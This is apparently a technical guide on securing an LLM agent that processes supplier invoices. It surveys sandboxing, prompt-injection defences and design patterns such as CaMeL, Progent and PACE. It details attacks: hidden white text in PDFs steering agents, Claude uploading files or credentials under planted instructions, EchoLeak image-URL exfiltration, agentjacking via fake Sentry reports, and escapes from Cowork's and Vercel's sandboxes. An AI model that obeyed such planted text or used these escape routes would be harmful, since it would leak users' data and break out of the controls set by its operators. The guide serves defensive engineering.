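| Gemini CLI | Docker, Bubblewrap, gVisor or LXC containers on Linux, and the same methods as Codex on macOS and Windows |
| Claude Code | Bubblewrap or Seatbelt with network limits, if the user turns them on |
| OpenHands | Containers, or workspaces on remote computers |
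| Mini-SWE-Agent | A choice of Docker, Singularity (another container system) or Bubblewrap |
| Hermes | Depends on which of six environments the user chooses; none when it runs locally |
| Pi | None built in; extensions add a process sandbox or a small virtual machine |
| Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | None |

The size of a harness doesn't predict whether it has a sandbox. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code but no isolation of its own. Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing that a partial one inside the harness's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This argument applies well to restrictions inside Python, but less well to operating-system controls, which Pi's extensions can add.

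The word "sandbox" can mislead a buyer. In OpenCode's code, it refers to a Git worktree, a separate working copy of a project. A worktree keeps two lines of work separate, but it doesn't stop a script from opening files elsewhere on the computer. OpenCode analyses each shell command and asks the user about those that touch files outside the project. This analysis can't determine what a Python script will do once the command has started.

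Claude Code's sandbox has gaps that a builder can close. By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder but can read almost the whole computer. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may ask to run it outside, subject to the normal permission rules, and an administrator can turn this option off. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's file tools rely on its permission rules instead, and NVIDIA recommends placing these tools, along with hooks and local MCP servers, under the same restrictions. (A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session.)

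A company can also put the entire harness in a sandbox. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran the agents OpenClaw, Hermes and PicoClaw in separate gVisor sandboxes. The models and the chat server that connected the agents also ran in gVisor. This isolates even an agent that has no protection of its own.

However, the model's scripts may then share a sandbox with the harness and its credentials. The invoice agent should keep the harness and credentials outside the sandbox that runs Python. If the harness also needs isolation, it can run in its own sandbox.

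### How Anthropic contains three products

In May 2026, Anthropic described the containment in three of its products. Each product uses a different method, because their users differ in how well they can judge what an agent is about to do:

| Product | Where the code runs | What the code can reach | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, new for each session | Files in that session | Nothing |
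| Claude Code | An operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | Most files for reading, the workspace for writing, and no network by default | Shell commands that need more access |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user selects and approved addresses | Which folders to share |

Claude Code's users are mostly programmers who can read a shell command. Anthropic designed Cowork for general office work and didn't want to ask its users about commands they couldn't understand, so it set a fixed boundary instead. A user can share a folder as read-only, with full access, or with permission to write but not delete.

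Cowork's agent loop originally ran inside the virtual machine, so no part of the harness outside it could grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. Anthropic says moving the loop had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code. The virtual machine no longer restricts the MCP servers, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

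Anthropic also says that between mid-2025 and January 2026 it received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the clearest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a hook defined there before asking whether the user trusted the project. Because a stranger could have written those settings, Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading them.

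In another failure, from the exercise in which an employee ran a colleague's harmful prompt, the prompt asked Claude Code to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that only file limits that hide the credentials, or network limits that block the address, would have prevented this.

An outside researcher found that files could leak from Cowork through an approved domain. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API, so the network proxy allowed that domain. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked the destination domain but not which account would receive the files.

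Anthropic fixed this with another proxy, inside the virtual machine, which accepts only requests that carry that machine's session credential. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as permission to use every function on it. By the same logic, a company that lets its agent reach a file-sharing site is also allowing it to upload files to any account there.

Running Cowork in an isolated virtual machine also hid what it did from the security software that many businesses use to watch each computer for suspicious activity. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. Anthropic also confirms that businesses' security software can't observe sessions run in the cloud.

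Anthropic concludes that the standard components (gVisor, the hypervisors and Linux's system-call filter) held, while software it had written itself failed. The failures it describes support this, though Anthropic chose which ones to publish. For a small company, the practical advice is to use an established sandbox and write as little of the isolation code as possible.

### Design errors in the boundary

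Early agent software often ran the model's code without isolating it. Dehghantanha reports that a 2024 study, *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, found 19 remote-code-execution flaws across 11 frameworks, which let an outsider run code of their choice on someone else's computer. Typically, as in the maths application, the software ran the model's text as code with the software's own access rights.

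Flaws of this kind have continued to appear. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities in software that uses language models. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds that code injection, in which a program runs outside input as code, is the most frequent weakness in the GitHub security advisories it examines, with 24 cases. Unsafe loading of stored data and command injection follow with 22 each. These counts are not limited to model-written code, so they don't show how many products still run it without a sandbox.

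More recent cases involve products with a strong boundary. On 23 July 2026, Accomplish AI disclosed that Cowork could escape its virtual machine on a Mac and read files across the computer, including private keys and cloud credentials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. A flaw in the Linux kernel let code inside the virtual machine become root, the account with full administrative control. Techzine explains that the virtual machine also had read and write access to the Mac's file system, so root could read and change files outside the user's chosen folder.

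Anthropic had written in May that Cowork's virtual machine could access nothing on the host except the chosen folder and a settings folder. Both descriptions could be accurate if the Mac shared far more than those folders and permissions inside the virtual machine kept ordinary accounts from accessing the rest. Anthropic's list of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms is consistent with this explanation. The virtual machine itself enforces four of them, and only the other two would still work if the agent became root.

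The design error is to share more than the task needs and rely on the guest (the system inside the virtual machine) to hide the rest. The host should share only the chosen folders, so that even code with root access can reach nothing else. The proxy that Anthropic placed inside the virtual machine has a similar weakness, because code with root access could presumably turn it off.

Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 people had run Cowork locally on a Mac before Anthropic updated it. Cowork sessions can now run in the cloud. Anthropic says a cloud session can reach local files only through the desktop app while it is online, and only in folders the user has connected.

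Another company, Armadin, found different weaknesses in Cowork for Windows. According to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026), the service that started commands in the virtual machine let the caller choose which account a command ran under, including root. The caller could also replace the list of approved domains for a single command. The service should take the account and the domain list from a configuration that the caller can't change.

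SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected the finding four days after Armadin submitted it in March. Anthropic argued that an attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer. That makes the flaw much less useful to someone who can only send a document. Malicious software on the computer could still use it to work inside the virtual machine, where a company's security software can't detect it.

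Vercel's sandbox has a flaw in its network limits. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security company AIR demonstrated the flaw in October. Code in the sandbox could send an approved server a specially made digital certificate. While checking the certificate, the server contacted an address that the attacker controlled and passed on data from the sandbox. The sandbox's filter didn't block this because the sandbox itself never connected to an unapproved address.

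AIR said Vercel had asked for time because it didn't yet know how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, but couldn't rule it out. When announcing a $1 million challenge to hackers to break its sandbox, Vercel had written that isolation holds only if both the virtual machine and the network controls hold.

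A server that receives data can pass it on to others, and the design error is to overlook this. A shorter list of approved servers reduces the risk, and a company that runs those servers can also restrict which addresses they contact. The invoice agent's script has no approved servers, so it can't pass data on this way.

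## Finding the tool combinations that let outside text do harm

The invoice agent's other tools run outside the sandbox that restricts the model's Python. Each does little damage alone, but a line in one supplier's PDF could cause the agent to use them together to send a competitor's prices out of the company. A builder therefore has to judge the tools as a set.

### How text in a document becomes an instruction

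In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can plant instructions in material that an application will retrieve later. They called this indirect prompt injection. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker typed the prompt. They demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications built with GPT-4. Instructions on a web page could steer Bing Chat even if people reading the page couldn't see them.

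The same thing could happen to the invoice agent in four steps:

1. A supplier sends a PDF with a sentence in white letters on a white background. The clerk sees an ordinary invoice and saves it.
2. The file reader extracts all the text, whatever its colour.
3. The harness appends the text to the context as a tool result.
4. The model predicts the next tokens from everything in the context, and may write the tool call that the hidden sentence requested.

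Willison reports that Abi Raghuram demonstrated this route against Notion, a workplace app, in September 2025. A PDF with hidden white text got Notion's agent to send out a list of clients through its web search tool. The design error was letting the search tool accept complete web addresses, which can carry data.

Greshake and colleagues describe other routes, such as an email that an assistant processes, an image, or website text that a user pastes into a chat. They also observe that an attacker may only need to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps. An assistant that reads and sends email could pass the planted instruction on to other people's assistants.

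Models are useful because they follow instructions, and business documents are full of instructions. An honest invoice might say "please confirm receipt by email", and the invoice agent might then send an email that nobody at the company wanted, without any attacker being involved. *The Curse of Helpfulness*, a 2026 paper, argues that real failures often come from harmless text of this kind, such as to-do notes and formatting hints, and tests models on it.

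Role labels don't reliably stop models from following such text. To find out why, Ye and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in each of five role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. When injected text imitated a trusted role, the model represented it internally as that role. A model can therefore give a sentence in a PDF the authority of a user's request, even though the sentence is labelled as a tool result.

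### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection attack, text that someone enters as data, for example in a web form, becomes part of a command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries:

```sql
SELECT total FROM purchases WHERE order_number = ?
```

The database engine receives the command and the value separately. It only compares the value with order numbers, whatever text takes the place of the question mark. An attacker who controls that text can look up a different order but can't add a command.

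A prompt has no equivalent of the question mark placeholder that separates data from instructions in a parameterised SQL query. David C describes marking data, training models and detecting attacks as attempts to impose that separation on a technology that lacks it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang likewise call delimiters and role labels good engineering practice but not "a hard security boundary".

These measures still lower the chance of a successful attack. *IH-Challenge* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to respect the order of authority among instructions. With the same system message, the trained model resisted prompt injection better than the original. Most of the extra safeguards that had helped the original model had no effect on the trained one, and some made it less resistant. A company should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

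An attacker can also try again. Suppose a defence stops 95% of attacks and a supplier sends 20 differently worded PDFs. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

or 64%. This is why Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls 95% a failing grade in security. Newer models do much better than that on some tests. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with Claude Code's automatic checks turned on. Willison wants more independent confirmation before relying on such results. Dehghantanha advises builders to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, which makes the choice of tools decisive.

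### Two rules for judging a set of tools

Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data to an attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

A single MCP server can have all three properties. GitHub's official server could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can write. It could also create pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that exposed private data. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, but they can't do this for combinations that users assemble themselves.

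Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It says that an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run on its own. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

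| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Theft of private data | The most serious results of prompt injection |
| Third property | Sending data out | Sending data out or changing something |
| If all three are present | Remove one | Remove one or supervise the agent |

The difference matters if the invoice agent can write to the ledger. Replacing a supplier's bank details sends no data out of the company, so the trifecta doesn't cover it, but the Rule of Two does.

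Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) welcomes that addition, but Willison later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change things as "safe". Meta has since relabelled it. Suppose an agent reads PDFs and can delete files from the incoming folder, but has no private data and no email. It satisfies both rules, yet a sentence hidden in one supplier's PDF could get it to delete other suppliers' invoices before anyone has paid them.

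Meta also lists problems that the rule doesn't address, including agents' mistakes, excessive privileges and misinformation in an agent's answers. A false account number in the invoice agent's report would be an example of such misinformation.

Meta allows an agent to swap one property for another during a session. For example, an agent could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens the ledger. The loss has to be permanent because the web text stays in the context. If the agent could communicate externally again, instructions in that text could lead it to send out what it had read in the ledger.

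### Marking the invoice agent's tools

David C suggests treating the worst case as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For each tool, the company can work out who writes the text it returns, what private information it reveals and what it changes or sends:

| Tool | Outside text | Private data | Sends or changes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | Yes, suppliers' PDFs | Yes, if the folder has other suppliers' invoices | No |
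| Ledger, read-only | Yes, in fields that suppliers filled in | Yes, purchases and prices | No |
| Ledger, with write access | Yes, in the same fields | Yes | Yes, payments and bank details |
| Python in the sandbox | Yes, the invoice's lines | Yes, the matching purchase | No |
| Inbox reader | Yes, suppliers' replies | Yes, earlier correspondence | No |
| Email sender | No | No | Yes, messages |

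The tools' results all enter the same context, so the agent has a property if any one of its tools has it. With the file reader, a read-only ledger and Python, it has the first two. The email sender adds the third, although it looks harmless in the table because it has only one "yes".

The table should describe what each tool's code does, which may differ from the tool's description. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described only as writing a file but also sends the file's size to a usage-tracking service. That tool belongs in the third column for both actions.

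The next step is to trace the paths by which a supplier's text could cause harm:

| Path | Possible harm | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF → ledger → email | A competitor's prices leave the company | Covers it | Covers it |
| PDF → ledger with write access | The next payment goes to the attacker | Doesn't cover it | Covers it |
| PDF → email | A supplier gets a false message in the company's name | Doesn't cover it | Covers it only if the agent also has private data or a sensitive system |
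| PDF → report | A clerk pays into a false account | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it |

The inbox reader also lets an attacker exchange messages with the agent, find out which attempts failed, and change the wording. The company can avoid this by having a clerk read the replies and save only the relevant ones to the folder.

### Removing email or fixing its recipients

Without email, the agent can no longer send prices to anyone. It can still compare invoices with purchases, which is most of its work, but a clerk has to write to the suppliers. If six of the week's 20 invoices contain a discrepancy and each message takes five minutes, the clerk spends half an hour a week writing them.

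Limiting an agent to fixed recipients preserves more of the benefit. In Meta's example of an email assistant, allowing messages only to trusted recipients is enough to remove the third property. This works against a stranger's spam because the stranger isn't on the list. It doesn't protect the invoice agent in the same way, because its recipients are the suppliers who write its PDFs.

| Version | What a planted instruction could still do | What the company gives up |
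|---|---|---|
| Email to any address | Send any price in the ledger to anyone | Nothing |
| Email to addresses on file | Send one supplier's prices to another | Messages to new contacts |
| Email only to the invoice's supplier, with no other supplier's data in the run | Send that supplier a misleading message or details of its own account | Queries that involve two suppliers |
| Drafts that a clerk sends | Put false or private information in a draft | Some of the clerk's time |
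| No email | Put false information in the report | The agent's help with queries |

For this task, the third version is a good compromise. It depends on the separate runs and restricted ledger credential described earlier, because a fixed recipient protects nothing if the context contains everyone's prices. The company can restrict it further by letting the model supply only the invoice number and expected total, while ordinary code writes the message.

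A message's format can let data leak even when the recipient is fixed. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork from May 2026. The agent could email its own user without approval, and the emails could contain images from outside websites. Opening such an email sent a request to those sites, and the request could carry private data. An invoice agent should send plain text without images or links.

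### EchoLeak and the answer on the screen

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. It could not send emails on its own, but researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal data through it. The attacker needed only to email an employee and wait for the employee to ask Copilot a question that brought that email into its context (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025).

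The way out was Copilot's answer. An app that displays an image has to request it from a web address, and the model could include private data in that address. The app made the request as soon as it displayed the answer, so the employee didn't have to click anything. Three defences should have stopped this:

| Defence | Design error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier to block injected instructions | It missed instructions that read like ordinary business text | Keep outside emails separate from internal documents |
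| A filter to remove external links from answers | It recognised one way of writing a link but not another | Remove all links and images except approved ones |
| A list of sites from which the app could load images | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch other addresses on request | Approve only services that can't forward requests |

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, before public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which also notes that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

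EchoLeak stands out because it required no click and gave an outsider a route to a company's internal files. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system, but Willison lists 14 earlier reports of data theft through AI products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023.

The invoice agent's tool table should therefore include its display. If the finance manager reads the report in an app that loads images automatically, loading an image can send data out even after the company removes the email tool. The company should display the report as plain text.

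A list of approved sites also needs maintenance. Willison reports that Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and showed that Salesforce's agent could leak customer data to it.

Even a tool that only reads web pages can send information. Anthropic's web fetch tool accepted addresses the user had typed or a search had returned, which prevented the model from composing an address that contained private data. But it also followed links on pages it had fetched. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that a website could learn a user's name, city and employer from the links Claude chose to follow. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following those links.

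ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary accounts in June 2026, closes many of these routes at once. It limits outgoing requests with fixed rules that don't depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI says planted text can still affect the accuracy of an answer, and that the mode is meant for people at higher risk because it reduces what ChatGPT can do.

Blocking the routes an agent could use to send out stolen data is better than trying to detect the theft afterwards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to Gmail. The request carrying the stolen data came from the service's own computers, so a company that monitored only its employees' browsers and devices could have missed it.

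### Agentjacking and text from a trusted tool

In the June 2026 agentjacking case, the planted text came from the error-tracking service Sentry. Apps send Sentry error reports with a key that is public by design, so anyone who finds the key can send a report too. A builder could miss this and mark Sentry as a trusted source because the company chose it and the agent only reads from it.

The false report reached the agent through Sentry's MCP server and was formatted like Sentry's own advice. In the tool table, Sentry brings in outside text, and the agent's shell has the other two properties because it can access private files and run programs.

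*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet succeeded in 85% of its tests on popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable public keys. An attacker could send false reports to these organisations, but the count doesn't measure how many had an agent that would follow the reports.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on false reports "in controlled testing". Tenet sells security for AI agents, and its success rate may not apply to agents with stricter settings. The design error exists whatever the exact rate. The Next Web notes that support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation carry the same risk.

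A builder should fill in the "outside text" column based on who can write the content, not who runs the service. For error reports, the harness could pass on only the error type, file name and line number, after checking that each has the expected form. The shell could run in a sandbox without credentials or open network access. The agent would lose some debugging details, but a false report could do far less harm.

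The invoice agent's ledger has the same weakness. The company owns the ledger, but suppliers may have written the delivery notes and product descriptions in it. Limiting the lookup to the fields the task needs keeps that text away from the model.

### A leaked key with no attacker

Both rules start from untrusted input, but combining tools can cause harm even without it. Adam and colleagues observed an example with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. A user asks an agent to start a project by copying a configuration file from another project, then asks it to publish the whole repository on GitHub. The file contains a private API key, so publishing the repository exposes the key.

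The user requested both actions, and both tools worked as they should. The agent can access private data and communicate externally, but it receives no untrustworthy input. Because it has only two of the three properties, it passes both the Rule of Two and the trifecta test.

Adam and colleagues argue that a fixed rule can't prevent such leaks unless it is very broad, such as a ban on network access. Users would soon turn off such a ban because they need network access to publish code. The right decision depends on what the repository contains at that moment.

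The proposed remedy uses software to analyse a tool's code and list its possible effects, such as writing files or contacting a network address. Small sandboxes inside the tool then check each effect against a policy specific to that call. The same tool could therefore publish an ordinary file but refuse to publish one containing a key.

The researchers tried the approach on one real MCP server, where it identified effects that no sandbox covered. The approach relies on tool developers to add the sandboxes and on someone having already written a correct policy. If the policy doesn't mark the configuration file as private, the key can still leak.

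A simpler check would catch many leaked keys. Before files are published, ordinary code can search them for text in the format of a known type of key and block publication if it finds any. This fixed rule doesn't interfere with normal publishing, but it can't recognise a confidential price list or a password that looks like an ordinary word.

The invoice agent could make a similar mistake with a spreadsheet. Suppose it copies last month's report as a template, and the copy has a hidden sheet with every supplier's prices. If the agent later attaches the new spreadsheet to a query, the supplier receives all of those prices. Checking the recipient wouldn't help, because the message goes to the right supplier. The company can prevent the leak by using an email tool that can't attach files.

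## Designs that limit what untrusted data can influence

Removing a tool or fixing its recipients blocks one route of attack at a time. A company can also keep the tools and limit what a supplier's text can do after the agent has read it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. Ordinary code enforces this limit, so the protection holds even if the text misleads the model. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and they propose six patterns that each restrict what the agent can do.

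### Fixed actions, fixed plans and separate readers

In the strictest pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the result. A customer service chatbot could work this way, choosing between a link to the customer's last order and a link to the password settings. For the invoice agent, the list might include "check this week's invoices", with ordinary code doing the checking. Instructions hidden in a PDF can't reach a model because no model reads the file. But the code then has to find the figures in every supplier's layout, which is the task the company wanted a model to do.

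In a looser pattern, the model fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and then email that manager. A planted calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can alter the text of the email. If the plan is only to read a PDF invoice, look up the purchase and email the supplier, text in the PDF can't add a payment.

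The company can also give each document to a separate model and restrict what that model returns. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an assistant must find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no. The model may count a malicious file as an invoice, but the file's author could have achieved the same result by sending an invoice.

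The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between a planning model that has tools but never reads untrusted text and a reading model that reads the text but has no tools. If the planning model needs an email address from a PDF, the reading model stores it under a name such as `$ADDRESS`. The planning model uses that name in its tool call, and ordinary code inserts the address when the call runs.

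This pattern stops untrusted data from adding new actions, but not from supplying false values. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes this flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers found. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can get the reader model to return a different address. The planner then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

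### How CaMeL tracks values

CaMeL addresses this flaw by recording where each value came from. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The planning model first turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python. An interpreter then runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool checks the labels on the arguments. The policy is ordinary code, so no model takes part in the decision.

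Suppose the company lets the invoice agent make payments, and the finance manager writes, "Check invoice.pdf against order 4471 and pay it if the totals match." The order is for £552. The PDF bills £552 too, but it also says that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The planner receives the request and the tool descriptions, but not the PDF. It might write this program:

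```python
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
billed = ask_reader("Find the total and bank account", invoice)
purchase = get_purchase(4471)

if billed.total == purchase.total:
    pay(account=billed.account, amount=billed.total)
else:
    query_supplier(purchase.email, purchase.total)
```

The reading model has to return an amount and an account number in a fixed format. The interpreter labels the values as the program runs:

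| Value | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `billed.total` | £552 | The supplier's PDF |
| `billed.account` | The new account number | The supplier's PDF |
| `purchase.total` | £552 | The ledger |
| `purchase.account` | The account number on file | The ledger |

The manager supplied the order number, so the PDF can't influence which purchase the program looks up. The totals match, and the program reaches the `pay` call. The company's policy for that tool might be:

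```
before pay(account, amount):
    if account did not come from the ledger:       refuse or ask a person
    if amount is more than the purchase total:     refuse or ask a person
    otherwise:                                     allow
```

The account number came from the PDF, so the check stops the payment. If the planner had written `purchase.account` instead, the money would have gone to the account on file. A hidden instruction to send a competitor's prices would have no effect, because no step in the program sends them.

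How well such a design works depends on its policy. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) examines the rule that CaMeL used for payments in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. Roughly, the rule allows a payment if the recipient comes only from the user's request and is allowed to read all the call's arguments. This is too strict when a user asks the agent to pay a bill, because the account number is in the bill rather than the request. It is also too lax, because it doesn't restrict where the amount comes from. If a user asks the agent to repay Joe for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a false web page can inflate the payment.

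### Gaps in the tracking

Labels also have to reflect the data that a program's decisions depend on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give the example of a program that emails an outsider only if an account balance is above a threshold. The email reveals that the balance is above the threshold even if its text doesn't mention the balance, and CaMeL blocks the email.

But CaMeL can miss a variation on this. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, removes the mark if the balance is low, and then sends an email if the mark remains. When the balance is high, the step that removes the mark never runs, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret. The email goes out and reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into longer text could make CaMeL treat it as trusted. They built their own interpreter and proved in Lean,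 a proof-checking language, that it has no leaks of this class.

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The coordinator put a summary of the applications into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, including an instruction that an attacker had planted in the database, and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

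The remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels and keep the labels attached. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. An invoice agent that uses a sub-agent to read PDFs would need the same arrangement.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL agents complete fewer tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, ran CaMeL and an undefended agent on AgentDojo with three models. The attack figures are for whichever group of attacks worked best:

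| Model | Tasks solved, undefended | Tasks solved, CaMeL | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 62.6% | 35.1% | 48.0% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.7% | 60.0% | 99.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 73.8% | 57.0% | 100% | 36.1% |

Other teams found CaMeL more secure than this. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. However, it solved only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while two less restrictive defences solved 59 each. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67% for the original system. The teams used different test setups, so a company can't assume any of these figures applies to its own agent.

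Much of CaMeL's loss in task completion comes from its policy checks. Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with one model and 34 with another when the checks were off, but 18 with each model when they were on. The checks blocked every attack in the runs that finished, while a few attacks succeeded without them.

The second model also increases token use. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, used 29.6 times as many because it calls the planner again at every step with the full history, whereas CaMeL's planner writes the whole program once.

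### Progent's rules for tool calls

Progent keeps the ordinary agent loop and checks each tool call against a list of rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed the rules to cover tool names and arguments. For order 4471, they might be:

```
allow read_file     when path == "invoice.pdf"
allow get_purchase  when order_number == 4471
allow pay           when account == ACCOUNT_ON_FILE and amount <= 552
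```

Progent blocks any tool call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow the agent's permissions and requires approval for changes that expand them.

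Suppose the PDF leads the model to propose a rule that permits payments to the new account. The solver classifies this as an expansion, and the approver can reject it. Unlike CaMeL, Progent doesn't track where the account number came from, so it would allow the call if the first rules permitted payments to any account.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The number of tasks completed changed little on either benchmark. In most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded, the attacker's tool had a name and description much like those of a legitimate tool.

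In the main tests, every expansion was approved automatically to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%, and human review of the rules and every expansion reduced it to 0%. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions.

Xiang and colleagues criticised Progent for letting unrestricted outside text reach the model that updates the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that planted text could relax those rules. The solver check that Shi and colleagues describe answers this objection, as long as somebody reviews the expansions. They also say that Progent doesn't cover attacks on the agent's written answers, so a false account number in the invoice agent's report would get through.

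### PACE's provenance checks

PACE, from October 2026, combines rules about permitted effects with a record of where values came from. It lets the model read untrusted text and choose its next action as usual, then runs two checks just before each tool call. If the invoice agent tries to pay the new account, PACE freezes the call so that its arguments can't change, then compares the account number with values from earlier tool results and finds it in the PDF.

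The path check blocks a call if it finds a route from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. The effect check compares the call with permissions that PACE derives only from the user's request. These can include the operation the agent may perform, its target and a maximum amount. For example, a payment to an account that the request doesn't cover fails this check.

Li and colleagues prove guarantees for a strict version of PACE but tested a more permissive one, which can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it. Their test of the separate parts, on 1,167 cases with the Qwen model, explains why:

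| Version | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | AgentDojo tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Effect check only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Complete tested version | 0% | 67.2% |

The path check alone makes the agent nearly useless, because most work involves data from outside. The effect check provides most of the security.

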